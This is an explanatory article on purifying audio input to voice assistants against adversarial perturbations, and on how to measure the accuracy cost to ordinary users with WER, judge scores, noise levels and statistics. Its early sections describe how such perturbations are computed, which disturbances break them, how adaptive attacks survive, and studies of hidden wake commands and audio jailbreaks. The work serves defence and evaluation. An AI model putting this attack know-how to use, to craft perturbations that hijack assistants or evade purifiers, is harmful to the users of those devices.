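# Measuring what audio purification costs ordinary users of voice assistants

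## What it means to purify audio, and why ordinary users pay for it

Audio purification is a security measure for voice assistants and other AI systems that take spoken input. The operator alters every incoming recording before the model processes it, for instance by adding faint noise or compressing the sound, to destroy signals that an attacker may have hidden there. Such a signal, called an adversarial perturbation, is a small, computed change to a recording that makes a model misbehave. It may make the model answer a request it would normally refuse (a jailbreak) or make an assistant carry out a command that nobody in the room spoke.

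Almost everyone who talks to an assistant has a benign task, meaning an ordinary and harmless request such as a timer or a weather report. The operator's filter degrades those recordings too, and these users get nothing in return for any lost quality. What they can lose depends on how the assistant turns sound into an answer.

### From a spoken request to an answer

Suppose a user asks: "Hey, what is that beeping noise coming from the kitchen?"

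In a cascaded design, a speech recognition model transcribes the recording, a language model writes a reply, and a third model speaks it. The original ChatGPT Voice worked this way, according to *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), OpenAI's launch post for its current voice models. The language model receives the ten words but not the beeping. It can guess at a smoke alarm or an oven timer, but it has no evidence for either, and nothing in the text to indicate that the speaker sounds frightened or is a child.

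An audio-language model takes sound directly as input, usually through an audio encoder, and answers in text or speech. Software first converts the recording into a mel spectrogram, a picture of the sound with time on one axis and pitch on the other. It cuts the recording into short overlapping slices and measures the energy in a few dozen frequency bands in each slice. The bands, called mel bins, are wider at higher pitches, roughly matching the resolution of human hearing.

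The audio encoder is a neural network that turns this picture into a sequence of vectors, which are lists of numbers that capture what the sound contains. *ALMGuard* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2025) names OpenAI's Whisper as the mainstream choice of encoder. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues, 2025) gives the encoder's output as 750 vectors of 1,280 numbers each for Qwen2-Audio, an open model used in several of the field's experiments. A small connecting network, the projector, then converts the audio vectors into a form the language model can use, and the model processes them in one sequence with the vectors for any text.

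The beeping and the fear in the voice can survive when a model processes speech directly. OpenAI engineers Uberti and Malkani (2026) write in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that cascaded systems ignored cues such as tone and pacing, while models that process speech directly kept details that transcription loses. Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* that feeding a model continuous sound preserves vocal nuance but gives attackers more opportunities. The extra detail also gives a purifier more to damage. A purifier can harm a cascaded system only by causing wrong words, but in an audio-language model it can leave every word intact and still flatten the voice or erase the beep.

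People use both designs in late 2026. Since July, ChatGPT Voice has run on GPT-Live, which takes in and produces audio directly. OpenAI counts more than 150 million people a week who talk to ChatGPT through features such as Voice and Dictation. Outside developers have been able to build on the same model since September (OpenAI, *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, 2026), so the big providers are no longer the only ones who decide whether to purify. Google launched Gemini 4 Live on 2 December (McNeal, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Live*, 2026), and it already runs in the Gemini app. Tom's Guide's *Apple’s Siri AI still lags behind Gemini and Alexa+* also names Amazon's Alexa+ and Meta's Muse among the rivals to Apple's assistant. The cascade is still on sale too. Mistral's Voxtral 3 family offers separate models for transcription and speech synthesis, with a toolkit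 that joins them to a reasoning step, according to kv.by's *Mistral AI представила Voxtral 3*, a Russian-language trade report.

### Why a small perturbation is fragile

Perturbations break because of the way they are usually computed. *SpeechGuard* (Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues, 2024), a study from Amazon, describes an attacker who has full access to the model and picks a reply that agrees to the harmful request. For every sample in the recording (a single measurement of air pressure), the attacker calculates which direction of change would make that reply more likely, then changes the sample slightly in that direction. The attacker trims any change that exceeds a fixed limit and repeats the process many times.

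A four-second clip at 16,000 samples per second contains 64,000 numbers, and the attacker's perturbation is a pattern of small changes across all of them. A single change has almost no effect. The attack works because thousands of them together match the sensitivities of one particular model. Disturbing the changes at random breaks that match, so their effects no longer add up.

Speech is much more redundant than the perturbation. A vowel lasts a thousand samples or more and spreads across several frequency bands, and speech encoders learn from noisy recordings. A moderate disturbance should therefore destroy the perturbation before it makes the words unintelligible, and purification depends entirely on this difference.

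Sadasivan and colleagues found that small changes to the audio stop some attacks but not others. They computed a noise that made Qwen2-Audio respond as if someone had said "Hey Qwen". When they played the noise through a laptop speaker and recorded it on a phone, any change to the recording's sample rate stopped the attack, though the original digital file survived small changes. Shifting the audio in time also stopped attacks, until the researchers included such shifts when computing the noise.

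So a disturbance mostly breaks a perturbation when the perturbation's maker did not plan for it. An adaptive attack, designed by someone who knows which purifier is in use, may survive a setting that stops all other attacks. The operator's natural response is to use a stronger setting, and every user must then accept its effects.

### How purifiers disturb the pattern

The simplest purifier adds random noise, which takes almost no computation. Peri and colleagues reason that the encoder tolerates this noise, which can "drown out" the perturbation. Operators usually set the amount by signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the power of the speech relative to that of the noise, in decibels. Some defences instead add noise of a fixed size, which obscures a quiet speaker more than a loud one.

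Other purifiers discard detail. Compression passes the recording through a codec, which compresses the sound and then rebuilds it. MP3 drops components that a listener would hardly notice, where an attacker who wants to stay inaudible has reason to hide a perturbation. A neural codec such as EnCodec rebuilds the sound from patterns it learned in training, which are unlikely to include a computed perturbation. EnCodec was the most effective defence that Sadasivan and colleagues tried. Downsampling keeps fewer samples per second, which removes every frequency above half the new rate, including part of the hiss that separates an "s" from an "f". Smoothing replaces each sample with an average or median of its neighbours. Quantization rounds each sample to a coarser scale, which erases many of the smallest changes. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists all of these among the input defences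 that researchers have explored for speech recognisers.

A denoiser works more selectively, estimating which part of the recording is speech and suppressing the rest. Spectral gating, a classic method, sets a threshold in each frequency band and turns down whatever falls below it. Diffusion purifiers such as AudioPure add noise, then use a neural network to remove it step by step, along with the perturbation. The removal may improve security less than its heavy computation suggests. In speaker verification, which checks that a speaker is who they claim to be, *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) attributes most of the gain in robustness to the added noise. If the same holds for assistants, the removal step would have to be justified by the cleaner speech it gives ordinary users. A denoiser built for speech may well suppress other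 sounds too, such as the beeping in the kitchen.

Resynthesis goes further than any of these and rebuilds the speech from an intermediate description, such as a sequence of learned speech units, so none of the original waveform reaches the model.

Every purifier has a purification strength, a setting that controls how much it alters the recording. These settings share no common unit, and a higher value means more alteration in some purifiers and less in others.

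| Purifier | Strength setting | Stronger purification means |
|---|---|---|
| Added noise | SNR, or the noise's standard deviation | lower SNR, larger deviation |
| Compression | bitrate | lower bitrate |
| Downsampling | sampling rate | lower rate |
| Smoothing | length of the averaging window | longer window |
| Quantization | number of levels | fewer levels |
| Spectral gating | percentage of noise reduction | higher percentage |
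| Diffusion | noise added before removal | more noise |

Purification does not stop attacks that work through plain words. Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, sort attacks by whether they exploit the meaning of a request, the manner of speaking, the waveform or the model's internal representations. Purifiers target the waveform. Someone who wraps a harmful request in a fictional story speaks ordinary sentences, and a good purifier will preserve them.

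### Noise suppression for listening quality

Phones and browsers already filter microphone sound, which is easy to mistake for purification. In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *How can I improve noise suppression in OpenAI with WebRTC?*, a developer describes turning on the noise suppression and echo cancellation built into WebRTC, the standard technology for live audio in browsers. The assistant still picked up other people's voices, so the developer added OpenAI's own input filter on top. OpenAI's developer documentation explains that the filter has an adjustable strength and is meant to improve detection of when the user has finished speaking and the model's perception of the input, but it does not mention security.

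Noise suppression can use the same machinery as a denoising purifier, but it is judged by whether the speech comes out clearer, while purification is judged by whether the attack fails. Success at one does not imply success at the other. When Sadasivan and colleagues ran their recorded attack through spectral gating, the attack survived every setting they tried except the full one. A noise filter therefore does not make an assistant purified. The phone's own processing also matters for measurement, because the purifier's damage adds to whatever the phone has already done to the sound.

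The OpenAI and Google documents cited here don't appear to describe purifying audio for security. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-Live lists safety training, tests with generated audio, and safeguards that can steer the model or end the conversation when the system detects unsafe output, but it doesn't list altering the incoming recording. OpenAI's system card for the same models describes protections designed to be on par with those for text models, plus some specific to voice. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate* mentions echo reduction in the new translation model, but gives clearer playback as the reason. This evidence is thin, because a company may run a filter without advertising it, and OpenAI's list doesn't cover Amazon or Apple.

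### Everyone gets the same treatment

Operators use a purifier when they cannot tell which recordings carry a perturbation, because otherwise they could just block those recordings. Since the purifier cannot be limited to the perturbed recordings, it alters all of them. Even existing diffusion defences, which are more sophisticated, typically apply the same schedule to every input, according to *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026).

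The figures in this example are assumed for easy arithmetic, not measured. An assistant receives a million ten-word requests a day, and one in 10,000 is an attack. Purification raises the word error rate (WER) by one percentage point. WER is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. Purification also cuts the attack success rate, the share of attacks that get a harmful answer, by 50 percentage points.

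The users speak ten million words a day, so one percentage point is 100,000 additional word errors. There are 100 attacks, and purification stops 50 of them. That makes 2,000 word errors for each attack stopped:

(words per request × rise in WER) ÷ (share of attacks × cut in attack success) = (10 × 0.01) ÷ (0.0001 × 0.5) = 2,000

The number of requests cancels out, so the ratio of errors to attacks stopped is the same for small and large operators. The ratio depends heavily on the share of requests that are attacks. It would fall to 20 errors per attack stopped if one request in 100 were an attack, and it would be 200,000 if one in a million were. An operator can count words per request from its logs and test a purifier against known attacks, but it has no good way to count the attacks it fails to notice.

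Whether 2,000 errors is too many depends on what the attack would have done. Most misheard words only make the user repeat a sentence. Stopping a jailbreak may prevent serious harm, or may only deny someone an answer they could have found with a search engine, and in either case the ordinary user gets no direct benefit. But when an attacker plays a sound in a public place to hijack other people's devices, the scenario that worries Sadasivan and colleagues, the purifier protects the same people who put up with its errors. The case for purifying audio is much stronger for an assistant that can send money than for one that reads out recipes.

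Other defences also affect ordinary users. Feng and colleagues found that a guard model, which screens requests, and a defensive prompt, which instructs the model to be careful, both made models refuse more harmless requests. Damage from a purifier is harder for users to notice than a refusal, because a user whose recording lost a word gets a confident answer to a slightly different question.

The 100,000 errors could be spread across one request in ten, or concentrated in far fewer requests from people in noisy rooms, who would find the assistant close to useless. The calculation also counts only words. If the purifier removed the beeping but kept all ten words of the question about the kitchen, the word error rate would not rise, but the user would still not find out what was beeping.

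## Setting up a fair test of the cost

In the last example, we assumed a one-point rise in word error rate. To measure the actual change, a tester has to run an assistant with and without the purifier and keep everything else the same.

### Running the comparison

The tester first chooses one model version and one text prompt to use both with and without purification, because wording alone can change a score. In *MMAU-Pro*, Kumar, Sedláček and colleagues (2025) had other language models reword the questions of a listening test, and the accuracy of one small audio-language model rose from 43.4% to 48.6% on the same audio. A shift of five points could easily hide the damage from a mild purifier. The model should also pick its most likely word at every step (greedy decoding), since random word choice makes answers vary between runs even without purification.

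Every recording then goes through the model twice, once unaltered and once purified. Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues (2025), in *When De-noising Hurts*, tested a denoiser this way at the Indian health company EkaCare. They took 500 recordings of mock medical consultations, made nine noisy copies of each, and had four speech recognisers transcribe every version with and without the denoiser. This produced 40,000 transcripts, in pairs where only the use of the denoiser differed. An extra run with the purification strength at zero is also worthwhile, because purifier software often converts the sampling rate or file format, which can do damage of its own.

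The tester repeats the whole test at several purification strengths, since the operator will have to choose one. In *SPIRIT*, a study of defences for speech models, Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues (2025) added white noise at three amplitudes. The lowest strength tested should be one at which the purifier does almost nothing, because users may tolerate only weak purification. Jin and colleagues build a tolerance limit into their own defence by capping how far answers to harmless requests may drift from the undefended model's.

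The security test has to use the same system as the cost test. The defence that Djanibekov and colleagues favour, activation patching, replaces some of the model's internal values with values computed from a cleaner copy of the recording. When they measured resistance to attacks, the cleaner copy was the recording from before the attack, which no operator would have. They did this to keep the denoiser's artifacts out of the security result. When they measured the cost, they used a denoiser to produce the copy, so the two results describe different systems.

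The recordings should include both clean speech and speech recorded in noisy places, with separate results for each. Clean speech shows how much worse the assistant works for a user in a quiet bedroom after purification. Noisy speech shows whether the purifier makes a bad recording worse, which an average over both would obscure. Chondhekar and colleagues added noise by computer, which gives exact control over its level, but they acknowledge that this leaves out the echo and the mix of sound sources in a real clinic.

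Some purifiers, including added noise and diffusion, use random numbers, so the same recording comes out slightly different each time. The tester runs these purifiers with several seeds (starting values for the random number generator) and reports the average and the spread. Running 500 recordings with five seeds shows how much the random numbers affect the results, but it adds no new voices, so the sample size is still 500.

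Refusals and empty answers should be counted separately. In a transcription test, an empty answer means that every word in the clip counts as missing. If five out of 500 clips of similar length come back empty, those five alone add about one percentage point to the word error rate (WER). An operator would want to know this because a model that stops answering needs a different fix from one that mishears. A clear report gives the share of refusals, the share of empty answers, the WER over all clips, and the WER over the clips that both runs transcribed.

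Attack tests can make a defence look better than it is. Djanibekov and colleagues searched the model's replies for stock phrases of agreement, and they acknowledge that this method counts meaningless output as safe. One defence they tried adds a constant to some of the audio encoder's internal values. By their count it stopped 100% of attacks, but in its mildest version the model's transcripts of clean speech had a word error rate of 86%.

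### Counting wrong words

The formula for the word error rate is

WER = (S + D + I) ÷ N

where S, D and I count the wrong, missing and extra words (substitutions, deletions and insertions) and N the words spoken.

Suppose a user says "Please remind me to take the hydroxyzine at nine tonight" and the transcript reads "Please remind me to take a hydralazine at nine". Two of the ten words are wrong, one is missing and none are added, so the WER is (2 + 1 + 0) ÷ 10, or 30%. Added words also count as errors, so the WER can exceed 100%.

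Word error rate (WER) counts every wrong word equally. Confusing hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, with hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure, adds one error, as does hearing "a" for "the", though only the drug error could hurt somebody. A purifier could therefore leave the WER unchanged while shifting errors from articles to drug names. A tester can detect this by listing the words that matter in the assistant's job, such as names, numbers and "not", and reporting the errors on those words separately.

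The tester should standardize the transcripts before counting errors. Chondhekar and colleagues treat "5mg" and "five milligrams" as the same, expand contractions and strip punctuation. Without such rules, a purifier that only changes how a model writes numbers would seem to make its transcription less accurate. The tester should set the rules before seeing any results and apply them to both runs.

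How error rates are combined across clips also matters. Liu and Peng (2019), in *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*, use the standard definition, which divides the total errors in all clips by the total words. Averaging the clips' error rates would give one mistake in "Stop timer" the same weight as ten mistakes in a twenty-word sentence, since both are 50%.

### Scoring whole answers

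Most users want an answer and never see a transcript. In *AIR-Bench*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 mark each answer from 1 to 10 for usefulness, relevance, accuracy and comprehensiveness. This version of GPT-4 could not process audio, so the researchers gave it a written description of the recording and a reference answer that GPT-4 had written. They scored each answer twice, swapping its position with the reference, because the order affected the mark.

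Unlike WER, such a judge score can weigh errors by how much they matter. Hearing the wrong drug name should lower the score a lot, and hearing "a" for "the" should not lower it at all. The score also works for questions about music or a barking dog, where there may be no words to count. When three native English speakers compared pairs of answers to 200 questions, their preferences matched GPT-4's a little over 70% of the time. That agreement is good enough to rank models that are far apart, but not to tell whether a purifier makes answers slightly worse.

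The average also doesn't show how the loss in quality is spread across answers. A fall from 7.0 to 6.5 could mean that every answer got slightly worse, or that one answer in twelve fell from 7 to 1. The share of answers marked 3 or lower would distinguish these cases.

A judge may score a fluent answer well even if the model misheard the recording. With the defence that left it with an 86% word error rate, Djanibekov and colleagues' model still got a judge score of 5.97, compared with 6.77 with no defence. The judge may have rewarded plausible guesses, or the model may still have understood the recordings and only stopped transcribing them on request. Someone would have to read a sample of the answers to find out.

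### Choosing the recordings

LibriSpeech is a collection of recordings of people reading public-domain audiobooks aloud. Every clip has a known transcript, so the dataset works well for measuring WER. It has an easier test set, test-clean, and a harder one, test-other. Its weakness is that people rarely talk to voice assistants the way they read audiobooks aloud.

AIR-Bench Chat, the part of Yang and colleagues' benchmark with open-ended answers, has about 2,000 questions: 800 on speech, 400 on environmental sound, 400 on music and 400 on speech mixed with environmental sound or music. The speech questions mostly test whether a model understands the words. A cascade of Whisper and GPT-4 scored 7.54 on them, ahead of every audio-language model in the comparison, although GPT-4 received only a transcript. A purifier that removed all emotion from the voice might not lower a model's score on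 these questions.

The usual benchmark for general audio understanding is *MMAU* (2024), which has 10,000 multiple-choice questions on speech, sound and music. *Alignment Is All You Need* (2026) describes it as the most widely adopted benchmark in the field. Many testers run only a 1,000-question subset called test-mini. MMAU's successor, MMAU-Pro, has 5,305 harder questions, some with ten answer options and some about recordings up to ten minutes long. *AudioRSI* (2026), a paper on training models to reason about audio, includes both benchmarks among its test sets.

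The older benchmark is probably the better one for measuring a purifier. Foo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *All That Glitters Is Not Audio*, ran eight models on both benchmarks with the recordings and then without them. One MMAU question asks for the source of the "moo" sound, which nobody needs to hear. On average the models scored 68.6% on MMAU with audio and 44.6% without, and 50.0% and 36.0% on the multiple-choice questions of MMAU-Pro. A purifier can damage only the part of the score that comes from listening, which is 24 points on MMAU and 14 on MMAU-Pro. So the tester should report the loss as a share of that part:

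share of listening lost = (accuracy without purifier − accuracy with purifier) ÷ (accuracy without purifier − accuracy with no audio)

A 2.4-point drop from 68.6% on MMAU is a tenth of what the average model gained from the recordings. On MMAU-Pro's questions about environmental sound, scores with and without audio differed by only 2.9 points, so a purifier that deleted every sound would barely change them.

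Kumar and colleagues defend their benchmark, MMAU-Pro, with a different test, in which text-only language models scored between 16% and 33%, compared with 29% to 40% on MMAU. The newer questions are therefore harder to guess. But many audio-language models gain little from hearing the recordings, though the gain varies a lot between models. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the audio with noise, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's score fell from 52.2% to 30.6%, but Audio Flamingo 3's fell only from 51.7% to 47.2%. The tester therefore needs to run the model under test itself without audio. Foo and colleagues left the recording out altogether, because a silent recording can itself change a model's answers.

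Multiple-choice answers can also be marked wrong for reasons unrelated to hearing. Foo and colleagues compared automatic marks with human ones on 185 answers whose format caused trouble. Text matching agreed with the humans in 26.0% of cases, and a language model used as a judge agreed in 97.2%. A purifier that makes a model wordier would lose points under text matching even if every answer were right.

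### Putting noise settings on one scale

Researchers describe added noise in units that a reader cannot compare directly. The signal-to-noise ratio solves this:

SNR in decibels = 10 × log₁₀(speech power ÷ noise power) = 20 × log₁₀(speech RMS ÷ noise RMS)

The root mean square (RMS) of a signal is the square root of its average squared sample value, and it measures the signal's overall strength. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB, the speech has ten times the power of the noise. At 0 dB they have equal power, and below that the noise is stronger.

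Djanibekov and colleagues give their noise as 5/255, 15/255 and 25/255, on a scale where samples usually run from −1 to 1. They borrowed the 255 from attacks on images, where each pixel has 256 levels of brightness. Converting these figures to a signal-to-noise ratio requires an assumed speech level and the type of noise. An RMS of 0.05 is plausible for speech in an ordinary recording, but they do not specify the type of noise for the defence. Uniform noise, in which every value between −a and a is equally likely, has an RMS of a ÷ √3. Gaussian noise, which follows the bell curve, has an RMS equal to its standard deviation. If the noise is uniform, 5/255, or 0.0196, gives an RMS of 0.0113 and a ratio of 20 × log₁₀(0.05 ÷ 0.0113), or about 13 dB.

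| Noise setting | SNR if uniform between −a and a | SNR if Gaussian with standard deviation a |
|---|---|---|
| 5/255 | 13 dB | 8 dB |
| 15/255 | 3 dB | −1 dB |
| 25/255 | −1 dB | −6 dB |

Changing only the type of noise shifts the result by almost 5 dB. At the strongest setting, every type of noise has more power than the speech.

Chondhekar and colleagues measure noise on two scales. They set their hospital sounds at 10, 30 and 50 dB but give their Gaussian noise as amplitudes of 0.001, 0.009 and 0.017. If those amplitudes are standard deviations and the speech has the same RMS of 0.05, the Gaussian noise levels are about 34, 15 and 9 dB. The strongest Gaussian noise in their study would then be about as strong as the weakest in *SPIRIT*.

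At a fixed noise setting, halving the amplitude of someone's speech lowers the SNR by 6 dB, for example from 13 dB to 7 dB. The SNR also depends on whether pauses are included in the measurement. Chondhekar and colleagues measure power only where there is sound. If half of a clip is silent, measuring over the whole clip would lower the SNR by 3 dB. A tester should compute the SNR of each clip, explain how it was measured, and report the range.

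### Telling a real difference from chance

Suppose a test has 500 clips of about 20 words each, or 10,000 words in total, and the WER is near 7%, roughly what Djanibekov and colleagues measured on clean speech with their mildest noise. If word errors are independent, the standard error (the typical size of the chance variation) is √(0.07 × 0.93 ÷ 10,000), or 0.26 percentage points. Comparing two separate sets of 500 clips multiplies this by √2, and multiplying again by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about ±0.7 points. That margin is too wide to distinguish a purifier that adds half a point from one that adds nothing. For the assistant with a million ten-word requests a day, half a point is 50,000 extra word errors a day.

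Halving the margin of error by adding clips takes four times as many. Pairing, which means using the same clips for both runs, needs fewer. A word the model gets wrong in both runs, such as a mumbled surname, cancels out, so only the words whose outcome changes affect the difference. Suppose the model makes 700 errors in 10,000 words without the purifier and 800 with it, and 600 errors fall on the same words in both runs. The purifier then corrected 100 errors and introduced 200. The margin on the one-point rise is about 1.96 × √300 ÷ 10,000, or 0.34 points, less than half of the 0.73 that two separate sets of clips would give.

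Both calculations understate the margin of error because errors cluster within clips. A slammed door or an unfamiliar accent can spoil several words in a clip, so 20 words from one clip carry less information than 20 words from 20 clips. If clips are 20 words long and the correlation between errors in the same clip is 0.1, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 and the margin by its square root, 1.7. This raises the unpaired margin from 0.7 points to 1.2.

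Clips from one speaker cluster in the same way. Liu and Peng, then at Facebook AI, simulated two recognisers with a known difference and computed 95% intervals that ignored the clustering. With groups of 30 clips and a correlation of 0.4, those intervals contained the true difference only 41% of the time. On real recordings, intervals that accounted for the clustering were about 1.5 times as wide as those that ignored it for conversations, and twice as wide for meetings.

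Their remedy, the blockwise bootstrap, is simple to program. The program draws speakers at random from the test set, allowing repeats, until there are as many as in the original. Each draw includes all of that speaker's clips, with the results from both runs. The program then computes the difference in WER and repeats the whole process at least a thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences form the interval. If the purifier is random, the results from all seeds for a clip stay together. If the test set doesn't identify speakers, *Modeling Dependent Structure for Utterances in ASR Evaluation* (2022) offers a way to estimate the groups from the data.

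Published comparisons sometimes omit this step. Chondhekar and colleagues set out to test for a statistically significant change but report no interval, and the smallest increase they found was 1.1 points. EkaCare employees acted out the consultations, so the 500 recordings may come from fairly few voices. Djanibekov and colleagues tested their defences on a tenth of AIR-Bench, which would be about 200 questions if they drew only from the chat part. If marks have a standard deviation of 2, an unpaired difference on 200 questions has a margin of error of about 0.4. One of their defences scored 6.83 against 6.77 for the undefended model, a difference much better explained by chance than by an improvement.

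A small pilot can show how many clips the full test needs. If 3% of words change outcome between the paired runs, as in the example above, a margin of 0.2 points requires about 29,000 words, or 1,400 clips of 20 words. With the same clustering within clips, the test needs about 4,200 clips.

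## Testing transcription and spoken answers after adding noise

Most researchers who test added noise as a purifier use white noise, which has equal power at every frequency and sounds like an untuned radio.

### How white noise hides speech

Vowels carry most of the power in speech, largely below about 1,000 hertz, and are much stronger than a moderate hiss. Consonants such as "f" and "th" are faint puffs of air whose power is spread over a wide range of high frequencies. A loud vowel can have several hundred times the power of the "th" in "thin".

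If the noise is 13 dB below the vowels, it has a twentieth of their power. A consonant with 1/500 of a vowel's power is then 14 dB below the noise, or 1/25 of its power, so the noise hides the consonant while the vowel stays clear. Noise also fills the short silence before a "t" or a "p", which is one of the cues that distinguish "stay" from "say".

"Fin", "thin" and "tin" differ only in the first consonant, so a listener who misses it has to guess from context. Guessing works well in a sentence about sharks but badly for surnames, street names and drug names, where the rest of the sentence gives little help.

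Speech models tolerate some noise because their training recordings contain it. When training includes similar sentences recorded near traffic or fans, or through bad microphones, a model that relies on faint hisses makes many errors, and training shifts it towards more robust cues. One such cue is how a vowel's sound changes as the mouth moves out of the consonant before it.

This training can make recognition of clean speech worse. *ASR Under Noise* (2025) compared versions of Whisper trained with and without added noise on Javanese and Sundanese, at signal-to-noise ratios from 20 to −20 dB. For the smallest Whisper on Javanese, noise training cut the word error rate at 0 dB from 101% to 91% but raised it on clean recordings from 60% to 65%. The two versions had equal error rates somewhere between 5 and 10 dB. These error rates are too high for practical use, and noise reduced the accuracy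 of larger versions of Whisper less. But an operator who retrains a model to cope with a purifier should still check how the retraining affects accuracy on clean speech.

### What noise did to Qwen2-Audio

Djanibekov and colleagues provide the fullest measurement of white noise as a defence. They ran Qwen2-Audio-7B-Instruct on LibriSpeech and AIR-Bench at three noise settings, and tested the same settings against computed perturbations using 246 harmful requests in synthetic voices. For comparison, they ran a spectral-gating denoiser with no added noise.

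| Defence | WER, test-clean | WER, test-other | Judge score | Attacks that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.64% | 5.25% | 6.77 | 20.5% |
| Noise, 5/255 | 7.25% | 21.30% | 5.96 | 97.6% |
| Noise, 15/255 | 15.56% | 40.64% | 5.47 | 98.6% |
| Noise, 25/255 | 27.88% | 58.10% | 5.25 | 95.9% |
| Denoiser alone | 3.40% | 6.80% | 6.28 | 99.2% |

The mildest noise added 4.6 points to the error rate on test-clean and 16 points on test-other. The two sets differ mostly in their speakers. When LibriSpeech was built, speakers whom an automatic recogniser transcribed worse were put into the "other" group. The same defence therefore added about three and a half times as many points to the error rate for speakers whom machines already misunderstood more often.

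If errors were independent, about 77% of ten-word requests on test-clean would be transcribed without a mistake before adding noise and 47% after. On test-other, the share would drop from 58% to 9%. Real errors cluster, so more requests than that would be error-free, but the gap between the two groups would remain wide.

Two causes probably contribute. Unclear speech is already harder to recognize, so losing a few consonants causes more word errors. The noise also had a fixed amplitude, which affects quiet speakers more. Djanibekov and colleagues do not give the signal-to-noise ratio for each set, so it is unclear how much each cause contributes. An operator could fix the second by scaling the noise to each speaker's level, but that would not help with the first.

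The judge score fell less sharply than transcription accuracy as the noise grew. Between the mildest and strongest settings, the error rate on test-clean nearly quadrupled, while the score lost only another 0.71 points. A language model can often work out a request from the words it can still make out, such as "weather" and "tomorrow".

Voice search shows a similar pattern. *SQuTR* (2026) is a benchmark in which a recogniser transcribes a spoken query and a search engine looks for matching text. When added noise lowered the signal-to-noise ratio from 20 dB to 0 dB, the word error rate of Whisper-Large-v3 rose from 4.10% to 7.75%. The quality of the search results, on a scale where 1 is perfect, fell only from 0.642 to 0.612. But it was 0.467 with a recogniser whose word error rate at 0 dB was 26.48%.

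Still, the gradual decline in scores makes the noise look less harmful than it is. Qwen2-Audio lost 1.52 points in total, 0.81 of them at the first setting, where the error rate on clean speech was still only 7%. The score may have fallen more slowly after that because it had little room left to fall. The lowest score for any defence in the study's table is 5.04, for a version of the model with heavily altered internal values, and 5.25 is close to that. With only about 200 questions, the step from 5.47 to 5.25 could also be chance, but the drop from 6.77 to 5.96 is too large for that.

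The study gives only a single average for AIR-Bench, so some of the early loss may come from music and everyday sounds that noise masks before it masks words.

The last column of the table is the most useful for an operator. Stronger noise did not stop more attacks, with the mildest setting stopping 97.6% and the strongest 95.9%. All three settings were past the point where more noise helped against these attacks, which did not take the defence into account. The denoiser stopped slightly more attacks and did less harm on every measure. The comparison somewhat favours the denoiser, though, because noise well below 5/255 might have stopped nearly as many attacks with much less harm.

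### Why an earlier study found little harm

Peri and colleagues, who proposed this noise defence for audio-language models, concluded that it did not significantly reduce the helpfulness of their systems. Djanibekov and colleagues tested the same idea and found heavy damage, mainly because they used far more noise.

Peri and colleagues kept the noise 24 to 60 dB below the speech. In the later study, the mildest noise was about 13 dB below the speech if it was uniform and 8 dB below if it was Gaussian. The appendix does not make clear which it was, and the paper calls random noise "uniformly distributed" only when describing a separate check, which found that ordinary noise could not jailbreak the model. Even if the noise was uniform, the later study's mildest setting had more than ten times the power, relative to the speech, of the strongest noise Peri and colleagues used, and about 50,000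 times the power of the weakest.

The choice of recordings probably widened the gap. Peri and colleagues used synthetic speech for their harmless questions, and noise seems to affect synthetic speech very little. In a side test by Djanibekov and colleagues, Whisper-large-v3 transcribed synthetic prompts with noise of 25/255 at an error rate between 0.3% and 4.0%, depending on the topic. At the same amplitude, Qwen2-Audio had an error rate of 28% on test-clean and 58% on test-other, although it uses a Whisper encoder. Part of this difference must come from the rest of the model. But the synthetic prompts were also short, clearly spoken and predictable ("Provide step-by-step instructions for..."), and perhaps louder. A team that tests a purifier only on synthetic speech could easily conclude that it does no harm.

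The two findings are therefore compatible, although the earlier one needs a correction. The earlier paper's appendix shows up to 12 fewer helpful answers per 100 at 30 dB, which is hard to call negligible. Neither team tested between 24 and 13 dB, and the performance of a model like Qwen2-Audio probably starts to drop sharply somewhere in that range.

These results don't show that everyone should use the weaker noise, because the attacks also differed. Peri and colleagues defended against perturbations about 60 dB below the speech. Djanibekov and colleagues allowed perturbations of up to 0.05 per sample, or about 13/255, and Whisper transcribed the perturbed prompts with error rates between 6% and 17%. Noise at 30 or 40 dB might not have disrupted perturbations that strong.

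### Noise with voting

Researchers were already trying to recover the accuracy lost to added noise before audio-language models became common. Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, adapted randomized smoothing, a defence from image classification, for speech recognition. The original defence adds different random noise to many copies of an input, runs the classifier on each and returns the most common answer. If an attacker's perturbation is small compared with the noise, the noisy copies of the attacked and original inputs look almost the same, so the most common answer seldom changes.

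The method comes with a guarantee. Suppose that a noisy copy of a recording yields a transcript close to some sentence, meaning within a chosen word error rate of it, with probability *p* greater than one half. Olivier and Raj prove that this probability stays above one half after any perturbation smaller than

R = σ ÷ 2 × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(1 − p)) = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, and the size of a perturbation is the square root of the sum of its squared samples. With σ = 0.02 and *p* = 0.9, R is 0.02 × 1.28, or 0.0256. Spread over the 64,000 samples of a four-second clip, that is an average change of 0.0001 per sample, roughly 54 dB below speech of ordinary level.

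Even fairly loud noise guarantees safety only against very faint perturbations. Doubling the noise doubles the guaranteed radius R, which gives the operator a reason to add more. Computing the guarantee also takes thousands of runs per recording, which Olivier and Raj concede is impractical for large recognisers. The guarantee also applies only where the noise is added. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026) shows that adding noise to the waveform gives a different guarantee from adding it to the features computed from the waveform. Peri and colleagues use a simplified version of the method, with a single noisy copy and no vote.

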